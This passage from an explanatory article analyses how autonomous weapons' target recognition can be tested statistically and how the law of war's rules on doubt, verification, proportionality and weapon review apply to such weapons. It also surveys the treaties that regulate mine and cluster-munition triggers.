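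The 95% figure means that a weapon that errs, on average, more than once in 10,000 encounters has less than a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a mistake. The chance that a weapon that passes is good enough also depends on how many bad designs reach the test, so it may not be 95%.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 30,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
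| 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1 million | 97% |

A weapon that only just meets the requirement will almost always fail this test. A weapon has to be ten times better than the requirement to have about a three in four chance of passing.

If the weapon makes one error in 30,000 trials, testers can rule out only error rates above about 1 in 6,300. Another 17,000 trials without an error would bring the limit back to 1 in 10,000. But if engineers change the software to prevent that error, strictly speaking the trial count for the new version starts at zero.

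Testers can run 30,000 trials without firing munitions, because each trial is an encounter with a new object. An aircraft can carry the sensor and software over a road without a warhead. At one new vehicle every ten seconds, 30,000 encounters would take about 83 hours. Civilian vehicles are easy to find. Enemy tanks are harder to find, but testers usually need fewer of them because a force can tolerate more missed targets than wrongful strikes. For example, 59 trials without a miss are enough to show that a weapon misses fewer than 5% of tanks.

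The test images need to show different vehicles. If 30,000 images show only 100 lorries, testers learn little more about errors caused by resemblance than they would from 100 trials, and the upper limit they can put on the error rate is about 3%.

Testers can try to reduce the number of trials needed by recording match scores as well as errors. In the scoring example, they could use 1,000 scores to estimate the average and spread for non-targets, and from these calculate a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 32,000 at a threshold of 4. The calculation assumes that the normal distribution still holds at scores that almost no object in the test reached. If one non-target in 1,000 is of a kind that always matches, the true rate is more than 30 times higher. A sample of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of containing no such object.

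These limits on the error rate apply only to the conditions in the trials. Suppose the weapon makes no errors in 30,000 trials on dry ground, which limits its error rate there to 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of its encounters in war take place in snow, where it errs 5% of the time, its overall error rate is about 1 in 200, or 50 times that limit. Adding snow to the trials helps, but if testers divide 30,000 trials equally among 30 sets of conditions, each set gets only 1,000. They can then still limit the average error rate to 1 in 10,000, but the rate in any one set only to 3 in 1,000.

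An adaptive adversary makes the average even less relevant, because it can choose the conditions that suit it. Testing for this requires a separate team to try to defeat the weapon, with the time and equipment a real opponent might have, and to try again after each correction. Such a test shows how much effort the team needed to fool the weapon, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the next war. The result is useful only if the real enemy is no more capable or inventive than the team.

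### Why nobody can test every combination

A vehicle's appearance depends on its type, the viewing angle, the distance, the weather, the season, the time of day, the ground, damage, partial cover and the objects around it. If each of these ten factors has only five possible values, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. To show that the error rate was no higher than 1 in 1,000 in every combination, testers would need 3,000 trials without an error in each, or about 29 billion in total. At one trial every ten seconds, this would take more than 9,000 years.

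Software engineers often reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of conditions instead of every combination. With ten factors of five values each, a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values at least once, such as snow with a damaged vehicle, or dusk with a steep viewing angle. This finds faults that any one pair reliably triggers, but it may miss faults that need three or more conditions together. Accidents often involve several conditions. In the Tornado accident, for example, the aircraft was descending towards the Patriot battery with a failed IFF while the battery lacked its normal communications.

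Some matching rules are much easier to test than others. If a mine's plate gives way at 150 kg, it will also give way at 200 kg, so testers can concentrate on weights near the threshold. With a neural network, testers cannot be sure what happens between tested points. It may recognise a lorry from 30 and 50 degrees but fail at 40. Shaya's results suggest that testing five viewing angles may be too few.

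### What simulation adds and misses

Simulation lets testers run large numbers of trials quickly. The radar simulator mentioned earlier could make 30,000 images in under 15 minutes. Simulation can also include situations that would be too dangerous or rare to stage, such as an airliner crossing the path of an incoming missile. The Department of Defense tells testers to use modelling and simulation whenever feasible to check changes to a weapon's software.

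Error-free simulated trials only show an upper limit on the error rate inside the simulator. Suppose that limit is 1 in 1 million, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would raise the real rate to 1%. The expected real rate is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the simulated figure. Running more simulations wouldn't reduce it, because the uncertainty comes from what the simulator omits. If developers also trained the network on images from the same simulator, it may have learned to rely on the simulator's simplifications, and tests in that simulator won't reveal this.

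For this reason, simulation is better at finding failures than at proving their absence. If a simulated weapon attacks a bus at dusk, testers can recreate that situation in a real trial. They can also run a sample of situations both in simulation and in real trials, and check that the weapon fails in the same ones. This comparison doesn't cover situations that nobody can reproduce safely, which are often the reason for using a simulator.

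### Retesting after an update

When engineers change a hand-written rule, they can often limit the effect to one part of a weapon's behaviour. Retraining a neural network usually alters many weights at once, so it can change decisions about objects unrelated to the reason for the update. Suppose a network classifies 28,500 of 30,000 objects correctly, or 95%. Retraining corrects 870 of its mistakes but introduces 570 new ones. Accuracy rises to 96%, but soldiers who knew which objects confused the old version now have to deal with 570 errors they haven't seen before.

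Testers can save time by running the new version on recorded sensor data. This works for a network that only labels images, but less well when the update changes where the weapon flies, because the recording doesn't show what the sensor would have detected on another route.

The recordings also lose value if developers keep using them to choose between versions. A version with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 trials without an error. If developers try 20 such versions, and the versions' errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. The final version therefore needs trials that its developers haven't used.

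The directive requires testing after any change, to check that critical safety features have not degraded. It also mentions a "state transition matrix", a table of how a weapon can move from one operating state to another, such as from searching to striking. Changes to this table may require new tests of the whole weapon. But retraining can change which vehicles trigger a strike without changing the table, so an unchanged table isn't enough reason to skip a retest.

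A weapon also needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those in the earlier review. Officials have to judge what "substantially" means. The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon's algorithms rapidly. The Patriot correction that reached Dhahran a day late showed why speed matters, but quick corrections leave less time for testing. The separate monitors described earlier ease this conflict, because retraining the network doesn't change them and engineers can keep using the monitors' earlier test results.

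In a memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons and sensors, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed services to reuse each other's test results. They may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This avoids waste when nothing relevant has changed. But false alarms depend on the birds, civilian drones and aircraft nearby, which can differ even when commanders face the same type of drone, so the rule works only if someone recognises a new setting as a material change.

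A weapon's surroundings can also change after it enters service. The directive requires monitoring to detect this, but monitoring may be inconsistent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three of the 10 didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey is too small to show how common the problem is.

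### A better-tested weapon or a narrower setting

A force can also make a weapon more predictable by using it in fewer types of environment, for less time and over a smaller area. If it fixes five of the ten factors listed earlier, for instance by using the weapon only at sea, in summer, by day, in clear weather and from one range of angles, the number of combinations falls from 9.8 million to 3,125. Testing each one 3,000 times would still take about three years at one trial every ten seconds, but testers could at least sample every combination.

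A smaller area also means fewer encounters. Suppose a commander accepts a 1% chance of a wrongful strike per mission. If the weapon will examine 1,000 non-targets, its error rate has to be about 1 in 100,000, which takes 300,000 trials without an error to show. If it will examine only 10, a rate of 1 in 1,000 is enough, and showing that takes 3,000 trials. Operational predictability also improves, because a commander who knows of only one radar in the area can say that the weapon is likely to strike that one.

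In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but not in close ground combat, where a child by the road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan that fired on the wrong location in 2009 and wounded two Rangers, after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the enemy. The distinction between settings is useful, but Ramos understates the difficulty of structured airspace. Patriot operated in airspace with planned routes and identification codes and still shot down two friendly aircraft. A setting is narrow only if few things in it resemble the target, and the sky over Iraq, full of coalition aircraft, didn't meet that condition.

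| | Better-tested weapon | Narrower setting of use |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Money and years of trials | Targets outside the limits |
| Who bears it | Mostly the developer, before use | The commander, on every mission |
| What can undo it | New software, surroundings or enemy tactics | Wrong or outdated knowledge of the area |
| Effect on unknown faults | Finds some of them | Limits the harm they can do |

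Better testing is worth its cost when a force can't choose the setting in which a weapon will operate. A ship has to defend itself wherever an enemy attacks it, including near busy airports and shipping lanes. For a loitering munition, narrowing the setting usually adds more predictability for the same money than better testing does, and it offers some protection even from faults that no tester has imagined. But the commander has to do reconnaissance before each launch and give up some attacks. An enemy that learns the limits can also exploit them, for example by moving its launchers into towns where the munition may not search.

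## How certain does the law of war require an attacker to be?

Even a well-tested weapon in a narrow setting may encounter an object that could be a tank or a bus. The law of war determines whether anyone may attack it. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined. The United States has not, but customary law, which binds states without a treaty, includes the same basic rules on distinction and proportionality. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, explains this in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

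### The rules on doubt and verification

The principle of distinction, in Article 48, requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks and military radars normally qualify by nature. The ICRC gives the contrasting example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which qualifies only while the army uses it this way.

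Four other provisions matter when an attacker isn't sure.

| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | If in doubt, treat a person as a civilian |
| Article 52(3) | If in doubt, presume that a house, school or other normally civilian object has no military use |
| Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives |
| Article 57(2)(b) | Call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the target isn't military, or that civilian harm would be excessive |

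"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. An early draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets as military. Sari recounts that Britain objected to this as an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the drafters settled on feasibility. The duty therefore concerns the steps attackers take, regardless of the result. A commander who takes every practicable step and still hits a bus has not necessarily broken the verification rule, while skipping an easy check may break it even if the target turns out to be a tank.

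### No agreed number

The Protocol doesn't define "doubt". Schmitt and Schauss (2019) write in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that the diplomats who drafted it debated the presumption of civilian status but didn't settle how certain an attacker must be. They add that a rule barring attacks whenever there was any doubt would contradict how states have always fought. In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC comes close to such a rule by telling attackers to seek more information even if they have only slight doubt. Many lawyers reject this because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari compares the standards that states have adopted instead.

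| Country | When an attack may go ahead |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Unless there is "substantial doubt" about the target's status |
| Norway | If the target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | If there is "reasonable certainty" that it is lawful |
| United States | If the attacker honestly believes, in good faith and on more than speculation, that it is lawful |

Only Norway's wording implies a numerical threshold, of more than 50%. "Substantial doubt" could mean a 20% or a 40% chance of error. The British manual adds that the rule on doubt doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The American standard concerns the attacker's honesty and evidence more than a probability. Earlier editions of the US manual denied that the Protocol's presumptions were customary law, a position Schmitt and Schauss considered mistaken. A 2023 revision introduced a presumption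 that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Armed forces sometimes adopt stricter standards as policy. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" about the target for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Schmitt and Schauss warn against using such policies as evidence of what the law requires, because they can demand more than the law does.

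Even Norway's standard can lead to different thresholds, depending on whether it applies to each object or to the weapon's overall record. In the scoring example, where 10 of 1,000 objects are targets, an object that scores 3.03 has an even chance of being a target. If the standard applies to each object, the threshold is therefore 3.03, and the weapon matches about 5 targets and 1 other object, so about 80% of its matches are right. If the standard only requires most matches to be right on average, a threshold of 2.5 is enough, and the weapon matches about 7 targets and 6 other objects. But it would then strike objects that score exactly 2.5, which have only a 17% chance of being targets. The Protocol's presumptions concern individual people and objects, which favours the stricter threshold.

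### A level that varies with the stakes

Schmitt and Schauss think an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, so they consider it a mistake to look for a single threshold of certainty. They compare this with the proportionality rule, which permits more harm to civilians when the expected military advantage is greater.

In their formula, an attack is lawful if the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, exceeds the harm from hitting a civilian by mistake, multiplied by the chance of that harm. The chance of achieving the effect depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the strike destroys it, and how far its destruction produces the wider effect the attacker wants. For example, killing an insurgent leader may do little to disrupt the group if it quickly finds a replacement.

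Let *p* be the chance that the identification is right, *V* the value of the effect, *H* the harm from a mistake and *n* the degree to which destroying the target produces the effect. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy whatever it hits, the formula reduces to *p* > *H* / (*H* + *nV*). When *n* is 1, this is the earlier rule for choosing between striking and holding fire.

| Target (values chosen for illustration) | *H* | *V* | *n* | Certainty required |
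|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fighter | 10 | 1 | 1 | 91% |
| Armoured vehicle | 10 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| Vital command post | 10 | 90 | 1 | 10% |
| Command post with a good backup | 10 | 90 | 0.1 | 53% |

In the third row, the formula taken literally allows an attack on a building with a 90% chance of being civilian, which leaves little of the presumption of civilian status. Schmitt and Schauss accept that speculation is never enough to justify an attack, but they don't say where speculation ends. They also insist that nobody should apply their formulas mechanically, since commanders can't put exact values on military effects or civilian harm.

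Other scholars set a minimum. Adil Haque would require at least a reasonable belief, supported by evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence against it, and more certainty when the target is less dangerous. Haque argues that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop a dangerous one. Geoffrey Corn proposes tiers borrowed from American law on police searches, with reasonable suspicion enough for ordinary military equipment and probable cause required for objects normally used by civilians. Schmitt and Schauss object that Corn's tiers are too rigid and that Haque relies on ideas from outside the law. But Haque's minimum would rule out the attack in the third row, and it fits the Protocol's presumptions better than a formula with no clear minimum.

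This disagreement matters more in practice for an autonomous weapon, because its software applies a numerical threshold whether or not the law supplies one. The military value of attacking a target can also change after launch. Destroying a command post matters less once the enemy has set up a backup, and an attack on retreating forces usually achieves less than one on forces still fighting. A commander can take such changes into account until the last order, but a weapon with a fixed threshold keeps using the value assigned to the target beforehand unless someone can update it.

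### Why a score of 0.95 is not 95% certainty

Suppose a weapon's software gives a vehicle a score of 0.95 for "enemy rocket launcher", and the commander using the weapon has to be 95% certain before attacking. The score doesn't show that the commander can be that certain, even if the software works as designed.

The system's confidence score may be based on the wrong mix of objects. If half the vehicles in the training set were launchers but only one in a hundred in the area is, a score of 0.95 that was well calibrated on the training set corresponds to about a 16% chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

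The software may also estimate only whether an object resembles a type of vehicle, while the commander has to know whether it is a military objective. If the software is 95% sure that a vehicle is a certain model of lorry, and one in ten of those lorries carries a launcher, the chance that the vehicle is that model and carries a launcher is 9.5%. Even a correctly identified tank may be a wreck whose destruction offers no military advantage.

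A high average accuracy can also hide a serious weakness. Trumbull imagines a munition that identifies armoured vehicles 99% of the time but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it examines ten of each, it matches about ten armoured vehicles and one bus, but if it examines ten armoured vehicles and a hundred buses, about half of its matches are buses.

Trumbull proposes changing how people use the weapon. They could launch it at night, when buses are probably empty, and program it to stay at least 500 feet from schools. These measures would greatly reduce the danger to children. But an empty bus is still a civilian object, so launching at night makes a mistaken strike less harmful without making the identification more certain. The exclusion zones do reduce mistakes, if the map is right and nobody is using the buses to evacuate a town.

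The legal test also depends on what else the attacker could find out. According to Sari, what is feasible depends partly on the risk to friendly forces and competing demands on reconnaissance aircraft. If a second drone could check a vehicle in a minute at no risk, a commander who is 95% sure should normally use it. A ship's crew with ten seconds before impact may have to act on weaker evidence. The weapon's score is the same whether or not someone could have made a further check.

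### Sari's four parts of verification

Sari argues that the duty to verify a target consists of four activities, which different people or machines can carry out at different times. They are gathering information about the possible target, assessing how reliable that information is, deciding whether such an object is legally a military objective, and confirming that the information and the legal decision apply to the particular object about to be struck, which Sari calls individuation.

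The duty to verify targets concerns specific people and objects. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the vehicle in front of a sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry. Sari also cites the war crimes case over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target, found none, and did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the town's walls.

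The duty also continues until the attack. A headquarters on an approved target list may stop being a military objective when the unit moves out, so the British manual tells commanders to review such lists constantly. In NATO's targeting process, a last identification just before the strike checks that the actual object matches the file on the target. When a weapon searches for its own targets, there is no particular object to identify at launch. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty at launch and that the weapon has to perform part of it.

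The table applies the four parts to the Harpy, which searches for radars, and to a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, which recognises targets in camera images. Sari assumes that the second weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and artillery and chooses among them, whereas in the SPICE-250's standard use a person assigns the target.

| Part of verification | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
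|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People build the signature library; the weapon detects emissions | People supply target data; the weapon searches with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | The weapon applies a confidence level that people set | The weapon does the same with learned visual features |
| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | People decide this before launch for each type of target |
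| Identifying the individual target | The weapon matches one emission to the library | The weapon classifies, ranks and tracks individual vehicles |

Sari considers Harpy's share of the work modest because it recognises a hostile radar by its emissions, which define that category of target, and strikes without a long delay. The second weapon relies on visual features that are only a proxy for military status, and it has to follow the right vehicle until impact. If it could also adjust its own profiles or thresholds, it would be harder to tell whether it was applying a legal judgement or making a new one.

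The contrast is useful, but Harpy also relies on a proxy. An emission shows what kind of radar is transmitting, but not always who owns it. If a neutral neighbour uses the same model, the signature alone cannot identify a radar as hostile. How closely Harpy's match corresponds to the legal category therefore depends on where it is used.

### The ICRC's case for deciding before activation

The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks but argues that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. The rules refer to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they require judgements about context that nobody can fully reduce to numbers. Because an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention, people must make these judgements before activating it.

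The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, even if the weapon finds its target hours later. It compares this with the rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment a mine is laid. Users have to be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period of operation. They also have to allow for changes they could reasonably foresee.

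The ICRC's standard is demanding. It considers an attack indiscriminate if a commander activates a weapon to attack troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. The weapon in the scoring example would fail this test at a threshold of 2, which gives 23 expected false alarms, but might pass at a threshold of 4, which gives 0.03. The ICRC does not give a figure for how likely a false alarm must be before users should expect it.

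In practice, this favors targets whose legal status rarely changes. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks used by soldiers may also strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

Sari objects that the ICRC's line between technical and legal tasks is unclear, because a machine that gathers information and checks its reliability is already carrying out part of the legal duty. He also argues that people cannot classify a particular object before the weapon has found it. If only people may make that classification, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept. Sari would drop the claim that people can never delegate legal assessments. He points out that the Protocol specifies who is responsible for verification but not which tools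 they must use, and that the French text is not limited to natural persons.

Under Sari's approach, people could delegate all four parts if the machine met the required standard and the military benefit outweighed any added risk to civilians. But if people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence, all else being equal, they would have to do so. Trumbull agrees with the ICRC that machines cannot take over these obligations, but thinks an operator can lawfully activate a weapon without knowing exactly where or when it will strike.

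### Testing the two views

Sari's objection about timing is partly right. A commander who launches a Harpy hasn't identified the radar it will attack. But if reconnaissance shows that every radar of a certain type within 20 km is hostile, the commander has good reason to think that whichever of them the Harpy finds is hostile. The ICRC could treat such evidence about a whole group as sufficient verification, and so avoid choosing between banning all autonomous weapons and letting machines make legal judgements.

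Sari could reply that this commander has in effect chosen a specific group of targets, so the weapon falls outside the expert group's description of an autonomous weapon. That may be true of three radars whose positions the commander knows, but it isn't true of a stretch of sea that any enemy submarine might enter later. The commander may still have good evidence that nothing else there would match the target signature.

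However, evidence about a whole group goes out of date. If there is a 1% chance each hour that a neutral radar of the same type arrives in the area, the chance that one has arrived within nine hours is almost 9%. The commander's judgement at launch has to cover that entire period, which is why the ICRC's approach leads to limits on time and area.

Sari himself argues that a weapon gives effect to the presumption of civilian status if it holds fire whenever its confidence is below a set level. This works only if confidence falls when the evidence gets worse. In the tests by Lehmann and colleagues described earlier, image networks' confidence often stayed high as artificial cloud ruined their accuracy. A weapon using such a network would apply its threshold correctly and still attack objects that a careful person would find doubtful. Sari's account leaves room for this objection because he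 treats the machine's adequacy as a separate question, but for learned systems that question is the harder one to answer.

Under both views, an attacker needs much the same evidence for a given launch, including estimates of what is in the area, how often the weapon will misidentify it and how quickly conditions may change. The difference between the views would matter most if a machine became better than people at verifying targets in busy places. Sari would then allow it to take over verification, while the ICRC would still require a person to judge the possible strikes in advance. Given current evidence of how these weapons perform in unfamiliar conditions, the ICRC's approach is safer because it doesn't depend on the weapon detecting its own errors.

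### When an attack has to stop

The duty to stop an attack under Article 57(2)(b) arises only when a problem "becomes apparent". If nobody is watching, the problem may never become apparent. For instance, a Harpy attacking a transmitting radar wouldn't break off because a bus was parked beside it, although a person who saw the bus might have to stop the attack.

The ICRC argues that orders issued in advance are not sufficient precautions by themselves, because the duty to stop continues. It wants people to be able to monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time. Weapons that can't be monitored and deactivated this way would need a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism and a backup that deactivates them. These mechanisms prevent strikes once a weapon no longer serves its purpose, but they don't help if circumstances change two minutes before impact.

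The ICRC thinks the rules on precautions may require a commander to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene, if using one is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. A commander couldn't excuse a failure to stop an attack by saying that the chosen weapon was too fast to stop. But where jamming makes every radio link useless, a weapon that depends on a link may not be a feasible alternative.

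### Proportionality without a known target

An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage depend on the target and its surroundings. Trumbull gives the example of a weapon that searches 100 square miles for tanks over 24 hours. It might find one in an open field, where a strike would probably harm no civilians, or one driving through a town.

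Averaging the possible death tolls doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the tank is in a village, where a strike would kill 20 civilians, and that a strike anywhere else would kill none. The expected toll at launch is two deaths. A commander might accept two deaths to destroy a tank but consider 20 clearly excessive. A commander who relied on the average could then justify launching a weapon that has a one in ten chance of making a disproportionate strike.

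The ICRC's approach rules this out because every possible strike has to comply with the law. The commander would have to exclude the villages from the search area or use another weapon. The ICRC does allow users to assess several strikes together when they are part of one attack with defined limits. For example, the advantage of destroying one radar may include its contribution to disabling an air-defence system. Unrelated strikes need separate assessments.

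Sari argues that the proportionality rule doesn't apply until someone or something has chosen a specific target. Since the weapon makes that choice after launch, the assessment has to happen then as well. He describes three ways to carry out that assessment.

| Option | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Return the decision to a person | A working link and enough information from the weapon's sensors | Slows the attack |
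| Automate the assessment | Software that can weigh civilian harm against military advantage | Needs judgement that current systems lack |
| Disengage when civilians may be at risk | Reliable detection of civilians and civilian objects | Gives up many attacks |

Returning the decision to a person works best for a loitering munition with a good link, because the munition can keep circling while the person looks. It works worst against an incoming missile. Automating the assessment would require information about how much the strike matters to the wider operation, which a camera can't measure. Even Schmitt and Schauss say that nobody can precisely calculate some of the values in their formulas.

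Disengaging is simpler for the software, since it doesn't have to determine how much harm would be excessive. But it requires an exclusion profile, which will miss some civilians. Sari adds that a weapon may be able to avoid endangering civilians in some places, but avoiding all damage to civilian objects is harder. A weapon that could not strike near any house, car or fence would be of little use in much of Europe. The most practical arrangement is probably to exclude towns before launch, have the weapon disengage if it detects civilians elsewhere, and follow Moyes's advice not to count on that detection when deciding whether to launch.

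### Soldiers who surrender or are wounded

The law also protects soldiers who surrender or can no longer defend themselves because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, while the uniform, weapon and body heat that a sensor detects stay the same.

Surrender has no single agreed sign. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France, among others, regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle may move much like one about to raise it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. A weapon trained to recognise raised hands as surrender would protect only those able to raise them.

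Sari's option of disengaging is of limited use here because the weapon must first recognise the signs. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violating the law. It thinks armed forces could be denying quarter if they used such weapons in large numbers and the weapons kept striking soldiers who were already wounded. Denying quarter means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law forbids.

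The law doesn't ban artillery shells, which can't recognise surrender either, but a person who chooses a particular group of soldiers as the target can look for signs of surrender before firing. If a weapon chooses the soldiers later, nobody may be looking. Limiting autonomous weapons to attacking vehicles reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a crew can surrender inside a tank whose engine is still warm.

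### Reviewing a weapon whose profile is learned

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by this article, but its army also requires legal reviews of new weapons. A review covers the normal or expected uses of a weapon, so it can't replace a commander's assessment of a particular attack. Reviewers might approve a munition for use against tanks in open desert but prohibit its use in towns.

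Reviewers can examine a mine's spring and the weight that triggers it, but they can't read a learned profile as a list of conditions and ask whether each one indicates a military objective. They have to infer what the weapon responds to from its training data and tests, and these may not reveal a shortcut such as recognising a vehicle by the ground around it. The ICRC argues that reviewers have to be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon's behaviour. If nobody can do this well enough to direct the weapon at a specific military objective or limit its effects, the ICRC considers it indiscriminate by nature.

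Changing the profile also creates a problem for legal review. According to the ICRC, states have to review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects targets. But engineers may retrain a network every few weeks. Requiring a full review of every new version may force soldiers to use software with known faults while they wait, but if small updates are exempt, they could add up to a weapon that behaves very differently from the one the lawyers approved.

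This could happen with the SPICE-250 without any change to the bomb. Its manufacturer advertises that it learns the characteristics of a target type before a strike. Lawyers might review the bomb when an air force buys it, and the air force might add a profile for a new type of vehicle years later. Testing that profile against 30,000 civilian vehicles could take the 83 hours calculated earlier, which may be longer than the commander is willing to wait.

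When States' lawyers review a weapon, they could also approve a procedure for adding new target profiles later. The procedure would specify what data a new profile needs, which error rates it must meet, who checks the results and where soldiers may use it. Any profile outside those limits would need a new review. This could work for profiles loaded before launch, because someone can test each one first.

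Checking a weapon in advance wouldn't work if it keeps learning during an attack, because the version that chooses the target might not have existed when reviewers assessed the weapon, or even when the commander launched it. The ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature if their users couldn't foresee the changes. Developers can avoid this problem by locking the target profile at launch, as long as the weapon can do its job without adapting in flight.

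## What rules limit target profiles and unpredictable weapons?

Under existing law, developers can choose whether to lock a target profile at launch. Treaties on mines and cluster munitions go further and specify how certain triggers must work, regardless of how carefully soldiers use the weapons. In Geneva, states have agreed on elements of a similar instrument for autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

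### Treaties that already regulate triggers

The oldest of these rules cover weapons that nobody controls any longer. A 1907 Hague convention requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid it loses control of it, and a torpedo to become harmless once it has missed its target.

Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to the CCW, limits failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup has to work in 99% of the mines that didn't destroy themselves. A manufacturer can test this without knowing where the mines will land, because the people nearby have little effect on how often a timer or battery fails.

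Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must meet the same standard unless the army marks the minefield, guards it and keeps civilians out with a fence or other means. The army can therefore limit either how long the mines work or who comes near them, but neither measure changes the target profile.

The protocol also bans one narrow target profile outright by prohibiting the use of mines designed to explode in response to the magnetic field of a common mine detector. Such a mine would have a very precise trigger, but it would kill the people clearing the minefield.

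The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans a much broader target profile by prohibiting mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The treaty dropped the word "primarily" from the 1996 protocol's phrase "primarily designed", which had let governments argue that a mine had another main purpose.

Governments still disagree about whether the Mine Ban Treaty covers anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuzes. Some of these mines have a tilt rod, a thin pole that triggers the explosion when something pushes it over. A tank can do this, and so can a child walking through long grass. The ICRC and many member states consider a mine anti-personnel if someone can set it off by accident, whatever its maker calls it. France, Germany and Britain, among others, have argued that the treaty doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines at all. France and Germany judge a mine by what its designer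 meant it to do.

Soldiers can fit an anti-vehicle mine with an anti-handling device, which explodes if someone tries to lift or disarm the mine. The treaty allows this and defines the device as one that reacts when someone tampers with the mine or "otherwise intentionally" disturbs it. But the device's switch senses movement and can't measure intent, and a farmer who nudges the mine with a plough may move it just as a soldier would.

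The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts sensor-fuzed weapons such as the SMArt 155 if they meet the conditions described earlier. Each submunition must be able to detect and engage a "single target object", but the treaty doesn't specify what that object may be or how often the sensor may be wrong. A submunition that reliably hit single buses would meet the conditions, although using it against buses would break other rules.

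Some governments have recently abandoned these bans. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined, and they want the option of using mines against an invasion. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although no clause in the treaty permits this. Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. The five that left the Mine Ban Treaty are still parties to the 1996 protocol, so they have given up the ban on a target profile but must still follow the rules on fencing and self-deactivation.

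### Moyes's rules for target profiles

Moyes proposes rules for target profiles in general. The Article 36 paper argues that such rules could cover both simple and complex systems, because every weapon that finds and strikes targets by itself needs a profile. Moyes would prohibit profiles that represent people and profiles that change during use, and would require users to know what falls inside a profile.

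The prohibition on profiles that represent people would cover a weight sensor set for a footstep as well as software that recognises a human shape, but not a profile for tanks, even though tanks have crews. One objection is that enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and a commander who can't use a munition that recognises armed men may instead shell the wood they are hiding in, which could kill more civilians. But the commander has at least chosen where and when to shell, while a weapon searching for human shapes may detect them anywhere in its area.

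A ban on profiles that change during use would prevent a weapon from learning in flight but still let engineers retrain its software between missions. A weapon that switches by itself between ten fixed profiles is a harder case, because the set of things it will strike changes even though the profiles stay the same. The rule would have to cover switching as well.

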